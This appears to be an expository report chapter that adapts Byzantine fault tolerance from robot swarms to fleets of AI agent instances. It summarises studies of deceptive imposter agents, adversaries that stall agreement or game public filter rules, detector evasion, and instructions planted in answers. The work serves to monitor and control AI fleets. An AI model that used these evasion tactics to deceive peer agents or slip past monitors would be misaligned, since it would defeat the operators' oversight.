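*Byzantine Resilience at Swarm Scale* (Wardega, von Hippel and colleagues, 2023) presents the Decentralized Blocklist Protocol, a method for robots that catch one another misbehaving. Before the mission, a central authority gives each robot an identity, which the robot uses to sign its messages so that no other robot can forge an accusation in its name. When a robot notices misbehaviour, it sends a signed accusation to its neighbours. Every honest robot passes the accusation on until the whole swarm has it, a technique called flooding.

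A robot that receives an accusation can't tell which side is lying. But if honest robots never accuse one another by mistake, at least one of the two must be Byzantine. Each robot therefore draws a graph with a line between each accuser and the robot it accused. It then computes a maximum matching, the largest set of lines in which no robot appears twice, and blocks both robots on each line in that set.

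Wardega and colleagues give an example with seven robots, numbered 0 to 6, following a moving target. Robots 1 and 6 are Byzantine and report false positions for the target. Robot 0 goes to the position robot 1 reported, finds nothing and accuses robot 1. Robot 5 does the same with robot 6. Robot 3 can see the real target, so it accuses both robots 1 and 6. The swarm matches robot 0 with robot 1 and robot 3 with robot 6, and blocks all four. The others now ignore what robots 0 and 3 report about the target, but these two still follow it and pass on messages.

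Blocking honest accusers limits slander, though it seems wasteful. A Byzantine robot that accuses 50 honest ones appears in only one pair, so it can get at most one of them blocked. *F* Byzantine robots can therefore get at most *F* honest robots blocked. But the swarm needs enough witnesses, because each Byzantine robot has to be paired with a different honest one. If the same honest robot is the only one to catch two Byzantine robots, the swarm blocks just one of them.

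The protocol doesn't need to know the number of Byzantine robots in advance, unlike W-MSR, a method in which robots ignore the most extreme values they receive. It does need a network in which accusations still reach every honest robot when the Byzantine ones refuse to pass them on. Wardega and colleagues tested it in three simulations:

| Task | Honest robots | Byzantine robots | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
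| Following a target | 200 | 100 | False sightings |
| Setting clocks | 100 | 45 | Times 1,000 steps ahead of the true time |
| Finding their own position | 120 | 50 | Positions wrong by up to 20 m in each direction |

In all three, the honest robots blocked every Byzantine robot, and their errors then fell to normal levels. This took about 400 time steps for the target and the clocks. Until then the attacks worked, and the attackers pushed some honest robots' clocks the full 1,000 steps ahead.

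### When honest members accuse wrongly

The honest robots in these simulations accused only on strong evidence. Under one rule, a robot accused another if the reported sighting was too far away for the message to have arrived in time. Under another, a robot made an accusation if it was close enough to see the reported target and didn't. Some checks on AI agents come close to this standard. For example, if an instance reports that its code passes the tests, another instance can run them. Other checks require judgement, such as deciding whether an instance had a good reason to open a certain file, and honest judges will sometimes get those wrong.

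Suppose that 10,000 instances each check five others, and that a check on an honest instance produces a false accusation 0.1% of the time. The fleet makes 50,000 checks, so there are about 50 false accusations. Almost all will be between different pairs of honest instances, and the protocol blocks both sides, so about 100 honest instances will be blocked. That is hard to justify if only one instance in the fleet is off-protocol. The protocol also keeps old accusations, so after ten such rounds, with different pairs each time, about 900 honest instances would be blocked.

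Wardega and colleagues leave mistaken accusations to future work. One remedy would be to act only when two of an instance's five checkers accuse it. If their errors are independent, the chance of that happening to an honest instance is about 10 × 0.001², or 1 in 100,000, so the fleet would act on a false accusation about once in ten rounds. But, as with two-stage tests, the errors often aren't independent, and two checkers would have to catch a misbehaving instance instead of one.

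### Paying to be heard

Robots can also be made to pay to report. In *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*, Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo had robots drive over a floor of black and white tiles and estimate the share of white ones, which was 25%. The robots kept their accounts on a blockchain, a shared record that each robot has a copy of. A smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain, handled the payments.

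A robot stakes 40 tokens to send an estimate. Once the contract has as many estimates as there are robots, it discards those that are too far from the swarm's current estimate and averages the rest to get a new one. The robots whose estimates it accepted get their stakes back and split the stakes of the robots whose estimates it rejected. In a swarm of 16 with three rejected estimates, the three senders lose 120 tokens between them and each of the other 13 gains about nine. Every robot also receives a basic income of 20 tokens at a time, at lengthening intervals. This income lets every robot start sending estimates and gives a robot that has recovered from a fault another chance.

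A robot that keeps sending outlying estimates runs out of tokens and can no longer send anything, so this works even if the robots aren't motivated to earn tokens.

In tests with 24 physical robots, up to nine were Byzantine and always reported 0% white tiles. The median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points, whereas a plain average of 15 honest and nine false reports would be off by about nine points. Strobel and colleagues also simulated swarms of up to 120 robots, a quarter of them Byzantine, in arenas that grew with the swarm. The median error stayed below 3 points, and a swarm of 120 took less than twice as long to agree as a swarm of eight.

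Some honest robots did badly too. In one long run, two sent poor estimates when they had seen only a few tiles, and earned much less than the others from then on. An AI instance that started with an unusually hard task could be disadvantaged in the same way.

The contract rewards agreement with the group, which is not always the same as accuracy. Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*, simulated "smart" Byzantine robots that exploit this. The contract's rules are public, so these robots know that it accepts anything within, say, 10 percentage points of the current estimate. They report 9 points below it, and keep their tokens while dragging the estimate down. If a share *b* of the reports come from such robots and the honest ones report the true value, the estimate settles below the truth by

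9 × b / (1 − b) percentage points

With a third of the robots Byzantine, this is 4.5 points. The filter limits the damage but never identifies the attackers.

### Agreements that need two thirds of the tokens

*Swarm Oracle* (Pacheco, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents a stricter token system for robots with different owners. Twelve robots had to agree on the colour of a landmark marked as valuable, while up to four attackers promoted the wrong landmarks, refused to report or physically blocked the view. Each report contains an observation, a vote and a deposit of a fixed fraction of the robot's tokens. The contract groups similar observations into proposals. It decides on a proposal once the deposits on it exceed two thirds of what all the robots together could deposit, and the side with more tokens wins.

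The threshold is two-thirds because a higher one would let attackers with less than a third of the tokens prevent any decision by staying silent, while a lower one would let them form a majority of the deposits and push through a false proposal. The system is therefore safe as long as attackers hold no more than a third of the tokens.

After each decision, the winners split the losers' deposits. The contract also issues new tokens to the winners, which reduces the share of tokens held by robots that didn't report. The earlier token economy had no such penalty for not reporting.

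In 200 trials with real robots, the swarm rejected every proposal that the attackers started. Pacheco and colleagues then simulated 400 longer runs in which the attackers began with exactly a third of the tokens. In five runs, the attackers took over, ending up with more than 60% of the tokens, because honest robots happened to make mistakes at the wrong moment. In the rest, the attackers lost influence with every agreement, and the average time to agree fell from 6 to 3.7 minutes.

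The system has a known vulnerability to copycats, robots that wait for reports from reputable robots and repeat them to earn tokens. Pacheco and colleagues suggest that robots could encrypt their votes and reveal them only after voting closes. This would stop copying within a vote, but not an agent that builds a good reputation through weeks of honest work and then misbehaves once.

Token balances may also help to separate faults from malice. In an earlier version of this approach, *A Generic Framework for Byzantine-tolerant Consensus Achievement in Robot Swarms*, Zhao, Pacheco and colleagues found that robots that lied consistently lost most of their tokens, while faulty ones kept or even gained some, depending on how bad the fault was. But an intermediate balance could belong to either a faulty robot or one that lies only occasionally.

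### Fake identities and newcomers

All these schemes count accusers, votes or tokens, so an attacker who can create members freely can win any count. This is known as a Sybil attack. If a fleet has 100 honest members, adding 50 fake ones would make a third of the total fake, and adding 101 would give the fakes a majority.

One defence against fake identities is an authority that decides who is a member. Wardega and colleagues rely on one to issue identities. Strobel and colleagues have to fix the list of robots at the start because their contract pays a basic income to every registered robot, so each fake identity would bring its owner more tokens.

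The alternative is to make influence depend on tokens and give newcomers none for free. An attacker who splits ten tokens among five identities then still has only ten tokens' worth of votes. But extra identities can still be an advantage, depending on how rewards are shared. Zhao and colleagues divide the losers' deposits equally among the winning robots, to keep rich robots from getting ever richer, and under that rule five identities earn five times as much as one.

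In Zakir and colleagues' swarm, robots can join during the mission, but a newcomer must contribute a number of valid estimates before it can vote. From time to time, each robot with a vote submits a list of suspects, and the swarm removes any robot that is on at least half of the lists. Each robot uses its own private method to choose suspects, so an attacker can't read the rules and stay just within them.

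The hardest test began with 12 honest robots, and two Byzantine robots joined each time the swarm removed a robot. The Byzantine share of the swarm reached as much as 80%. When newcomers had to contribute ten valid estimates before they could vote, the honest robots still voted most of them out, and the Byzantine share fell below a third by the end. When one estimate was enough, the newcomers soon had votes and used them to remove the honest robots.

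The swarm also removed some honest robots by mistake, especially when facing smart attackers. One reason is that the robots treated near-identical estimates from three or more members as a sign of collusion, but honest estimates also become similar as the swarm approaches the right answer. This rule would work badly for copies of an AI model, which often give similar answers for innocent reasons.

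The operator of an AI fleet starts every instance, so it can act as the authority and give each one its own key. The program that runs the instance should hold this key and sign the instance's messages, because an instance that could read other instances' keys could accuse or vote in their names. Any agents that an instance starts should share its single vote.

### Language-model agents that rate one another

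Researchers have started to apply ratings to language-model agents. In *DRF* (2025), each agent proposes a plan and the others rate it. The ratings change the agent's reputation score, which helps decide which agents get work. *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (2025) instead gives each agent a score between 0 and 1 based on its contribution to earlier answers, and uses the scores to weight what the agents say.

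Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, describe a rating service called Cairn, in which agents score the tools and agents they have used from 0 (harmful) to 1 (flawless). For each agent, Cairn keeps two numbers, *α* for good experiences and *β* for bad ones, which both start at 1. A rating *s* with weight *w* changes them to

α + w·s  and  β + w·(1 − s)

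The average rating is μ = α / (α + β). Cairn doesn't trust it fully until there is enough evidence, so the published score is

c·μ + (1 − c) · ½, with c = n / (n + 3)

where *n* is the total weight of the ratings so far. One rating of 0 for a new agent gives μ = 1/3 and c = 1/4, so the score falls only from 0.5 to 0.46. Ten such ratings bring it down to 0.18. A single liar can therefore do little harm. Old ratings also lose half their weight every three days, so an agent has to keep earning its reputation.

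Chard and colleagues tested the scoring on simulated agents that followed simple rules, such as always answering wrongly or giving every other agent a rating of 0. The ratings worked while honest raters were in the majority. As the agents that rated all others 0 approached half of the group, the share of honest agents with bad scores jumped from almost none to nearly all.

The results also depended on who got work:

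| How an agent chooses another to work with | F1 for finding agents that always answer wrongly |
|---|---|
| At random | 1.00 |
| More often if its score is higher | 0.94 |
| Only if its score is at least 0.5 and rests on enough ratings | 0.07 |

In the last case, badly rated agents get no more work, so nobody gathers the further evidence needed to confirm that they are misbehaving. This may not matter to a user who only wants to avoid bad agents, but an operator who wants to identify them would have to keep sending them some harmless tasks.

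### Should the agents discuss their suspicions?

*POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) asked the agents in a group to work out which of them had caused a failure. Each agent reviewed its own part in the task, noted anything odd in the others' behaviour and cast a private vote. The votes counted almost equally, with slightly more weight for an agent that blamed only itself. For comparison, a single language model read the whole record and named a culprit.

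The tests used three models and three sets of cases, from small groups with everyday tasks to a simulated trading firm with 12 agents. In the trading firm, the misbehaving agent might be a news analyst that invents a corporate scandal. The private votes beat the single evaluator in all nine combinations of model and case set, by up to 50 percentage points. When the agents first read one another's reports, they tended to agree on one suspect, often the wrong one. Letting them question each other afterwards took more computation and did not fix the problem.

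This matches the mathematics of voting. If 11 people judge independently and are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 75% of the time. If ten of them copy the eleventh, that falls to 60%.

The test was easier than real monitoring because the agents knew that something had gone wrong, and the program that counted the votes was given the number of culprits to name. The method therefore seems better suited to investigating known failures than to monitoring for new ones.

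Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters*, measured what suspicion costs when nothing is wrong. Four copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro discussed each move of a chess game against a computer and then voted. In some games, one of them was an imposter that argued for weak moves, using strategies that the researchers had evolved to be persuasive and hard to detect. A chess program scored the final positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, and each figure is the median of 20 games:

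| Group | Score |
|---|---|
| One agent alone | 0 |
| Four honest agents | +198 |
| Four honest agents, warned that one may be an imposter | +46.5 |
| Three honest agents and an imposter | −284.5 |
| The same, with the warning | +145 |
| The same, with a separate detector that shows the agents its suspicions | +30.5 |
| The same, with a separate detector that silently removes suspects | +262 |

The warning helped a lot when there was an imposter. When there was none, the honest agents accused one another, and sometimes themselves, played worse, and generated 57% more reasoning text. If the medians are taken at face value, the warning worsens play by about 150 centipawns in an honest group and improves it by about 430 in an infiltrated one. It therefore helps on average only if more than a quarter of groups contain an imposter, and misbehaviour in a working fleet should be far rarer than that.

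The separate detector was a small language model that read the discussion but took no part in it. It flagged only 34% of the imposter's turns, but a single flag removed the imposter for the rest of the game. The detector removed the imposter in 89% of games, after seven moves on average, and removed one honest agent across all games. Showing the detector's suspicions to the agents worked much less well because the agents misread them. Some concluded that if everyone else was above suspicion, they must be the imposter.

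An imposter in the group also hears why the others suspect it and can adapt. Adaptation can defeat an outside detector too. A simple detector based on pairs of words had an F1 score of 0.99 on early imposter strategies but 0.02 on later ones, so Le Mercier and colleagues trained their detector to adjust to a new strategy from 20 labelled examples.

These results come from one model and one game, and the imposter always had instructions to deceive. Even so, they suggest that language models are not yet accurate enough to be the error-free accusers that the blocklist protocol needs. When Gemini 3.1 Pro judged complete discussions, it missed 61% of the imposters. With labelled examples in its prompt, a leading model wrongly flagged 6% to 13% of honest agents. At the 6% rate, five checks on each of 10,000 honest instances would produce about 3,000 false accusations, and the protocol would block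 nearly 4,000 of the honest instances.

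## Reaching agreement when a few members cannot be trusted

Accusations and ratings work only if members can tell good behaviour from bad, and language models often can't. Resilient consensus avoids this problem by having the honest members combine everybody's reports with a rule that limits how far a few bad reports can move the result. Nobody has to find out who sent the bad reports. But the method assumes a maximum number of bad members, set in advance, and its guarantees fail if there are more.

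### The Byzantine generals

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes an army camped around an enemy city, with each division led by its own general. The generals communicate only by messenger and must agree on whether to attack or retreat, but some of them may be traitors. A traitor can tell one general "attack" and another "retreat", so the loyal generals count different votes and may reach different decisions. If every general saw the same set of opinions, they could all follow the majority, and a few traitors would affect the decision only when the loyal generals were almost evenly split.

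The problem therefore comes down to how one general, the commander, can send an order to the others, the lieutenants, in such a way that

- all loyal lieutenants obey the same order, and
- if the commander is loyal, they obey the order he sent.

Lamport and colleagues prove that, without signatures, it takes at least 3f + 1 generals to withstand *f* traitors. So three generals can't withstand even one. To see why, suppose that the commander tells Lieutenant 1 to attack, and Lieutenant 2 reports that the commander told him to retreat. There are two possible explanations:

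| | Commander | Lieutenant 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Case A | Loyal, and ordered both to attack | Traitor, and is lying about the order |
| Case B | Traitor, and sent two different orders | Loyal, and is reporting truthfully |

In case A, Lieutenant 1 has to attack, because the commander is loyal. He receives the same messages in case B, so he attacks then too. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 has to obey the "retreat" that he receives in case B, since he can't rule out that the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 1 is the liar. The two loyal lieutenants therefore act differently in case B, which breaks the first condition.

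The result above extends to larger groups. If 3*f* generals could withstand *f* traitors, three generals could withstand one by each playing the parts of a third of the group, which the result above rules out. Rough agreement, such as attacking within ten minutes of one another, still requires 3*f* + 1 generals.

When one of four generals is a traitor, each lieutenant tells the other two what order he received and then follows the majority of the three versions he has. If the commander is loyal, a loyal lieutenant has two true versions and at most one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they have the same three versions and make the same decision. To withstand more traitors, the lieutenants also have to pass on what others told them, and the number of messages grows quickly. One order takes 9 messages with one traitor among four generals, 156 with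 two among seven, and 3,609 with three among ten.

### Signatures and shared records

If the generals can sign their messages and nobody can forge a loyal general's signature, the same two conditions can hold with any number of traitors. A commander who sends two different orders is caught when the lieutenants show each other the signed copies, and the lieutenants then follow the same default order, such as retreating. Signatures only ensure that the loyal generals have the same information, so traitors can still win a later vote if they outnumber the loyal generals.

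The operator of an AI fleet can get much of this more simply. If all the instances post their messages to a single log that the operator controls, no instance can secretly send different messages to different instances, and ordinary software can count the votes. Outvoting *f* bad instances then takes only 2*f* + 1 instances in total, or three if one is bad.

Honest instances can still vote differently if they receive different inputs. Lamport and colleagues point out that a faulty sensor can give different values to different processors, and that even a working one can do so if they read it while the value is changing. Similarly, a tampered tool could return different results to different instances. The operator can avoid this by calling the tool once and giving every voter the same result. That shared result may still be wrong, so if it is important, it should come from several independent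 tools.

### Averaging without the extremes

Many robot tasks require the robots to agree on a number, such as a direction, a position or the time. In one simple method, each robot repeatedly replaces its value with the average of its own and its neighbours' values. But if a single robot never changes its value, all the others will eventually converge to that value.

LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, change this method slightly to get the Weighted-Mean-Subsequence-Reduced algorithm, or W-MSR. It has one setting, *F*, the largest number of bad neighbours that any honest member might have. At every step, each honest member does the following:

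1. It collects its neighbours' values and sorts them.
2. From the values above its own, it removes the *F* largest, or all of them if there are fewer than *F*. From the values below its own, it removes the *F* smallest, or all of them if there are fewer than *F*.
3. It replaces its own value with a weighted average of that value and the ones that remain. The weights add up to 1, and none may be smaller than some fixed positive minimum.

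Suppose *F* is 1, the weights are equal, and a member with the value 10 has neighbours with the values 9, 11, 12 and 100. A plain average would be (10 + 9 + 11 + 12 + 100) / 5 = 28.4. W-MSR removes the 100 from above and the 9 from below, and averages 10, 11 and 12 to get 11.

If these five members are all neighbours of one another and the bad one reports 100 every time, the honest values develop like this:

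| | Plain averaging | W-MSR |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 9, 10, 11, 12 | 9, 10, 11, 12 |
| After 1 step | 28.4 for all four | 10.5, 11, 11, 11 |
| After 2 steps | 42.7 for all four | 10.9, 11, 11, 11 |
| After 10 steps | 90.4 for all four | 11 for all four, to one decimal place |

W-MSR keeps every honest member's value within the range of the honest members' starting values, whatever the structure of the network. Any value above the highest honest one must come from a bad neighbour. Each honest member has at most *F* bad neighbours, so all such values are among the *F* largest it receives, and the filter removes them. It removes values below the lowest honest one in the same way.

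LeBlanc and colleagues simulated 14 members with starting values between 0 and 1, and made the best-connected one bad. With plain averaging, it drove the others out of that range and kept them from agreeing. With W-MSR, the others stayed inside the range and agreed, even when about half of the links were missing in nine steps out of ten. But the bad member could still have brought them to any number between 0 and 1 by keeping its own value fixed. This does little harm if honest values are close together, as with several good thermometers in one room. If honest estimates of a project's length range from two weeks to a year, a guarantee that the group will stay within their range is of little use.

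### Why a well-connected group can get stuck

The filter can also remove information that members need to reach agreement. LeBlanc and colleagues give an example with eight members in two groups of four. Each member is linked to the other three in its group and to two members of the other group. Suppose one group starts at 0, the other starts at 1, and *F* is 2. A member at 0 receives three zeros and two ones, removes the two ones and stays at 0. A member at 1 likewise removes the two zeros and stays at 1. The two groups never agree, although all eight members are honest.

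This network is well connected by the usual measure, connectivity, which is the smallest number of members whose removal would split the network. Its connectivity is 5, which equals 2F + 1. That is enough for older, more resource-intensive algorithms in which members know the layout of the network and send messages along several separate paths. Wardega and colleagues state that a connectivity of 2F + 1 is also enough for W-MSR, but the example shows that it isn't.

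What W-MSR needs is a property that LeBlanc and colleagues call robustness, which they define in two steps:

- A set of members is *r*-reachable if at least one member of the set has at least *r* neighbours outside it.
- A network is *r*-robust if, for every two non-empty sets that have no members in common, at least one of the sets is *r*-reachable.

In the example, nobody has more than two neighbours in the other group, so neither group is 3-reachable and the network is only 2-robust. An *r*-robust network always has a connectivity of at least *r*, but a network with a connectivity of 5, like this one, may not even be 3-robust. The eight links between the two groups make them hard to separate, but the links are spread evenly over the members. Each member filters by itself, so at least one of them needs enough neighbours outside its group.

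W-MSR guarantees agreement if the network is (2F + 1)-robust. While the honest members disagree, those with the highest values and those with the lowest form two separate sets. Robustness means that at least one of these sets contains a member with at least 2F + 1 neighbours outside it. Suppose it is the set with the highest values. At most F of those neighbours are bad, so at least F + 1 are honest and have lower values. The filter removes at most F lower values, so at least one honest value remains and pulls the member down towards the others. LeBlanc and colleagues also construct networks that are 2F-robust and fail to agree, so no lower level of robustness is enough in general.

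*A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control Systems* (2022) describes this stricter condition as the trade-off for an algorithm that takes little computation. The condition also requires a larger group. A network of *n* members is at most n/2-robust, rounded up, even if every member has a link to every other. Meeting the condition therefore requires at least 4F + 1 members, compared with 3f + 1 generals.

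Checking the condition is also hard because the definition covers every pair of sets, about 2.4 million pairs for 14 members and more than 10²³ for 50. *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (2022) notes that the problem is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large network.

Building a robust network is much easier than checking whether a network is robust. LeBlanc and colleagues prove that an *r*-robust network stays *r*-robust if each new member is linked to at least *r* existing ones. An operator who wants to allow for five bad neighbours per instance needs an 11-robust network. The operator could start with 21 instances all linked to one another, then link each later instance to any 11 earlier ones. A fleet of 10,000 would then have about 110,000 links, compared with 50 million if every instance were linked to every other.

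### Robots that stay close enough to agree

Robots move, so the links between them come and go. Saulnier, Saldaña and colleagues (2017), in *Resilient Flocking for Mobile Robot Teams*, present a controller that keeps a flock's network robust while the robots use W-MSR to agree on a direction of travel. The flock can't keep checking robustness itself, so the controller uses a substitute called algebraic connectivity, written λ₂. A computer can calculate it quickly from the strengths of the links, and it is higher for networks that are harder to split. Every network is at least λ₂/2-robust, rounded up, so W-MSR is safe to use if

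λ₂ > 4F

If all *N* robots have full-strength links to one another, λ₂ equals *N*. Nine robots that stay close together can therefore withstand two bad ones, which requires a λ₂ of more than 8. The eight-member network that got stuck has a λ₂ of 4.

The robots' movements depend on λ₂:

| λ₂ | What the robots do |
|---|---|
| Below 4F | Move only to strengthen the network, and don't update the shared direction |
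| Slightly above 4F | Travel in the shared direction while still strengthening the network |
| Well above 4F | Travel in the shared direction |

Saulnier and colleagues demonstrated the controller in simulation. They assumed that a bad robot may lie about its direction, even telling different neighbours different things, but moves as the controller requires. They made this assumption because other robots can easily detect strange movement with existing methods, whereas some lies are hard to detect. AI instances do not move, but the log of their tool calls may serve a similar purpose.

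### Choosing F

Wardega and colleagues tested W-MSR in much larger simulated swarms, on two of the tasks that they used for their blocklist protocol. They tried one value of *F* equal to the total number of Byzantine robots, which is safe wherever those robots are, and one much lower value:

| Task | Robots | F | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a target | 200 honest, 100 Byzantine | 100 | The target's position didn't spread through the swarm |
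| Following a target | 200 honest, 100 Byzantine | 15 | Some robots followed the target, but false sightings misled others |
| Setting clocks | 100 honest, 45 Byzantine | 45 | Robots couldn't update their clocks from their neighbours |
| Setting clocks | 100 honest, 45 Byzantine | 10 | Clocks ended up between the true time and the attackers' false time |

With *F* at 100, each robot needs at least 201 neighbours, but its radio reaches only four metres. At least 101 honest robots would also have to see the target themselves before the swarm accepted that it had moved. With *F* at 15, a robot with more than 15 Byzantine neighbours adopted their false values and passed them on, which strengthened the attack. The Byzantine robots also kept their influence, whereas the blocklist removes it. A value of *F* in between might have worked better, but the operator would need to know how closely the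 attackers cluster to choose it.

Both faulty and malicious members count towards *F*. A swarm whose sensors slowly gather dust may therefore reach that limit before anyone attacks it.

The need for F + 1 witnesses is a particular problem for AI agents, because often only one instance makes a discovery. Suppose that instances rate a software library's safety from 0 to 100. Most rate it 90, but one has found malicious code in it and rates it 0. Every neighbour removes the 0 as an extreme value. The instance that found the code averages its own 0 with the 90s it receives, so its rating rises towards 90. W-MSR handles a true report from a single instance in the same way as a false one. It therefore suits measurements that every member can make about equally well, but is a poor way to decide whether a rare warning is true.

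### Can language-model agents agree on a number?

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave language-model agents a very simple agreement task. Each honest agent starts with a random whole number from 0 to 50, and no agent has a reason to prefer one number to another. In every round, each agent announces a number with a short justification, sees what the others announced and votes on whether to stop. The game ends when two thirds of the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The group succeeds if all the honest agents then have the same number and one of them started with it.

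The agents ran on two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. In 600 games without a single bad agent, the groups succeeded less than half of the time:

| Games without bad agents | Success |
|---|---|
| All | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, told that there might be bad agents | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, with no mention of bad agents | 75.4% |
| Groups of 4, both models | 46.6% |
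| Groups of 16, both models | 33.3% |

Leaving out the warning also halved the time that Qwen3-14B's groups took to agree. This fits the chess experiment of Le Mercier and colleagues, in which a warning about imposters made honest groups play worse.

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four Byzantine agents to groups of eight honest ones. The Byzantine agents had instructions to prevent agreement while appearing cooperative, but they had to send every agent the same message. A single Byzantine agent made the success rate collapse, though the groups rarely settled on a bad result and mostly ran out of time. With four Byzantine agents in a group of 12, all eight honest agents had to vote to stop, so one hesitant honest agent could keep the game going. An operator would more easily notice a group that never decides than one that decides wrongly, but an attacker who only wants to stop the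 work would still succeed.

These results are weak evidence about the best current models, which are far stronger than either Qwen model. They also don't show that the classical algorithms fail with AI agents, because the agents weren't using one. The agents were told to look at what most others proposed and help the group agree, so they had to improvise a procedure. In the games without bad agents, a few lines of code could have switched every agent to the lowest number announced, and every group would have agreed after one round. It seems sensible to let ordinary software run the agreement procedure and use the language model only to produce the value that goes into it.

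### Filtering answers by quality

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, do use a fixed procedure, called Self-Anchored Consensus, which adapts W-MSR to written answers. Nobody can sort answers by size, so each agent sorts them by quality. It answers the question and has its own model rate the chance that the answer is correct, from 0 to 1. In each round, it does the following:

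1. It sends its answer to its neighbours and rates the answers it receives from them.
2. Among the answers that it rates below its own, it discards the *F* lowest, or all of them if there are fewer.
3. It writes a new answer with the help of the ones that remain, or keeps its old one if none of them is better.

Seven agents going through six rounds need 91 language model calls per question, with one call per agent for the first answers and two per agent in every round.

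Lee and colleagues compared this with CP-WBFT, an earlier method that gives more weight to agents that report high confidence. Each group had four strong honest agents. The other three were either two weaker honest agents and an adversary, or three adversaries. The adversaries gave a weak model's answers and reported a confidence of 1. With links between all the agents, a majority of the honest ones finished with the right answer on this share of the questions:

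| Test | Strong model | Adversaries | CP-WBFT | Self-Anchored Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mathematics problems | GPT-4o mini | 1 | 49% | 78% |
| 30 common-sense questions | GPT-5 | 1 | 17% | 83% |
| AIME 2025, a mathematics competition | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 1 | 0% | 77% |
| HMMT-25, a mathematics competition | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3 | 10% | 93% |

So agents do much better when they judge one another's answers than when they trust one another's confidence. But the last row shows that it can be better not to discuss the answers at all. The four GPT-5.6 Sol agents solved every problem before they saw the others' answers. Since they were four of the seven agents, a plain majority vote at that point would have scored 100%. Discussion lowered the group's score by seven percentage points, even with the filter. In the AIME test, the strong agents fell from 74% to 67% after discussion, while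 the weaker ones rose from 67% to 72%. On MATH-500, a larger set of mathematics problems, both kinds of agent improved, the strong ones from 68% to 72%.

The filter also differs from W-MSR in that it discards only answers with low ratings, while W-MSR removes extreme values at both ends. A wrong answer persuasive enough to get a high rating therefore always stays in. Lee and colleagues prove that, in a sufficiently robust network, no agent keeps an answer rated lower than the worst-rated answer from a reliable agent. This limits how low the ratings can be, but the answers may still be wrong. Their adversaries only repeated a weak model's mistakes and didn't try to persuade anyone. Overconfidence is also a danger, because an agent that rates its own wrong answer highly may discard the correct ones.

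### A panel of judges

In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, Jo and Park (2025) separate the agents that answer from the agents that judge. In their system, DecentLLMs, the workers answer a question independently. Several evaluators then score every answer from 0 to 20 on each of five criteria, such as whether it contradicts known facts or is inconsistent in its logic. The five scores form a vector. If evaluator *k* gives an answer the vector A(k), the combined score is the geometric median, the vector *z* that minimises

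Σ ‖z − A(k)‖

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the evaluators' score vectors. With only one criterion, it is the ordinary median. For example, if three honest evaluators score an answer 80, 85 and 90 and two dishonest ones score it 0, the average is 51 but the median is 80.

DecentLLMs chose the right answer to 71 of 100 difficult multiple-choice questions. Jo and Park compare it with systems in which a leader proposes an answer and the others vote on it. They credit these systems with 64 right answers if a proposal needs two thirds of the votes and 50 if it needs a majority. They didn't hold these votes, but assumed that the leader proposes an answer about a third of the way down the ranking in the first case and halfway down in the second. This shows what can happen with a mediocre leader, but an average leader might do better or worse. Having no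 leader also saves time when there are attackers. The evaluators took about 221 seconds to agree regardless of how many agents were bad, while systems with a leader need a new round each time a bad leader fails to win the vote.

Jo and Park tested how many bad evaluators the system could withstand on a single question. They started with eight honest evaluators and added bad ones that gave full marks to a planted wrong answer and no marks to the other answers. The system still chose a correct answer with six bad evaluators, but with seven it chose the planted one, although the honest evaluators were still in the majority.

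The margin was so thin partly because the honest evaluators disagreed a great deal, even though they used strong models for the time. One gave a wrong answer 17 points out of 100, and another gave it 94. A different wrong answer received a combined score of 83, above two of the correct ones and only five points below the winner. When honest scores vary this much, a few false ones can change the ranking. The planted answer was also easy to recognise, because the attackers had inserted advertisements and changed numbers at random.

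### When the values are free text

Lamport and colleagues state that all majority voting is based on the assumption that working processors produce the same output from the same input. Copies of a language model don't meet this assumption because even honest ones rarely write the same text. A vote on the exact wording would therefore usually produce no majority, and comparing meanings is unreliable too.

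Text answers also can't be averaged like numbers. W-MSR guarantees a result between the lowest and highest honest values, but no plan lies halfway between "rewrite the module" and "leave it alone". An agent that combines several answers into a new one may join parts that don't fit together and make a mistake that none of the other agents made.

A robot can compare a number it receives with its own value and discard it without any effect on its behaviour. A language model has to read an answer to rate it, and an attacker may have hidden an instruction in the answer that could change the model's behaviour. In both Self-Anchored Consensus and DecentLLMs, the model reads the planted text before the filter can remove it. An operator could reduce this risk by having a separate session, with no tools or memory, rate the answer and return only a number.

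The simplest remedy is again to have the agents vote on values with a fixed form, such as a yes or no on whether a piece of code passes its tests. Software can count these votes exactly, so the bounds for Byzantine agreement apply to the agents as they do to any other computers. However, the vote does not protect the explanation that comes with the value.

### An instance that acts alone

Consensus protects answers that the members share. A fleet that works on one problem together, as OpenAI's did on the Navier–Stokes equations, shares many answers, such as whether a step in a proof is correct. In most fleets, though, each instance has its own task, and no other instance works out the same answer. If an instance that is sorting a customer's files decides to email them to a stranger, agreement among the other instances on the answers they share would not stop it.

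An operator can require other instances to approve certain actions before one instance takes them. The program that controls the tools could, for example, refuse to delete a database unless at least two out of three other instances approve. If 10,000 instances make 100 tool calls each, applying this rule to every call would take three million reviews. Applying it to only the most dangerous 0.1% of calls would take 3,000, which is practical, but a misbehaving instance could still take any action that the operator hadn't identified as dangerous without approval.

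## When copies share a flaw, hide among the rest or influence one another

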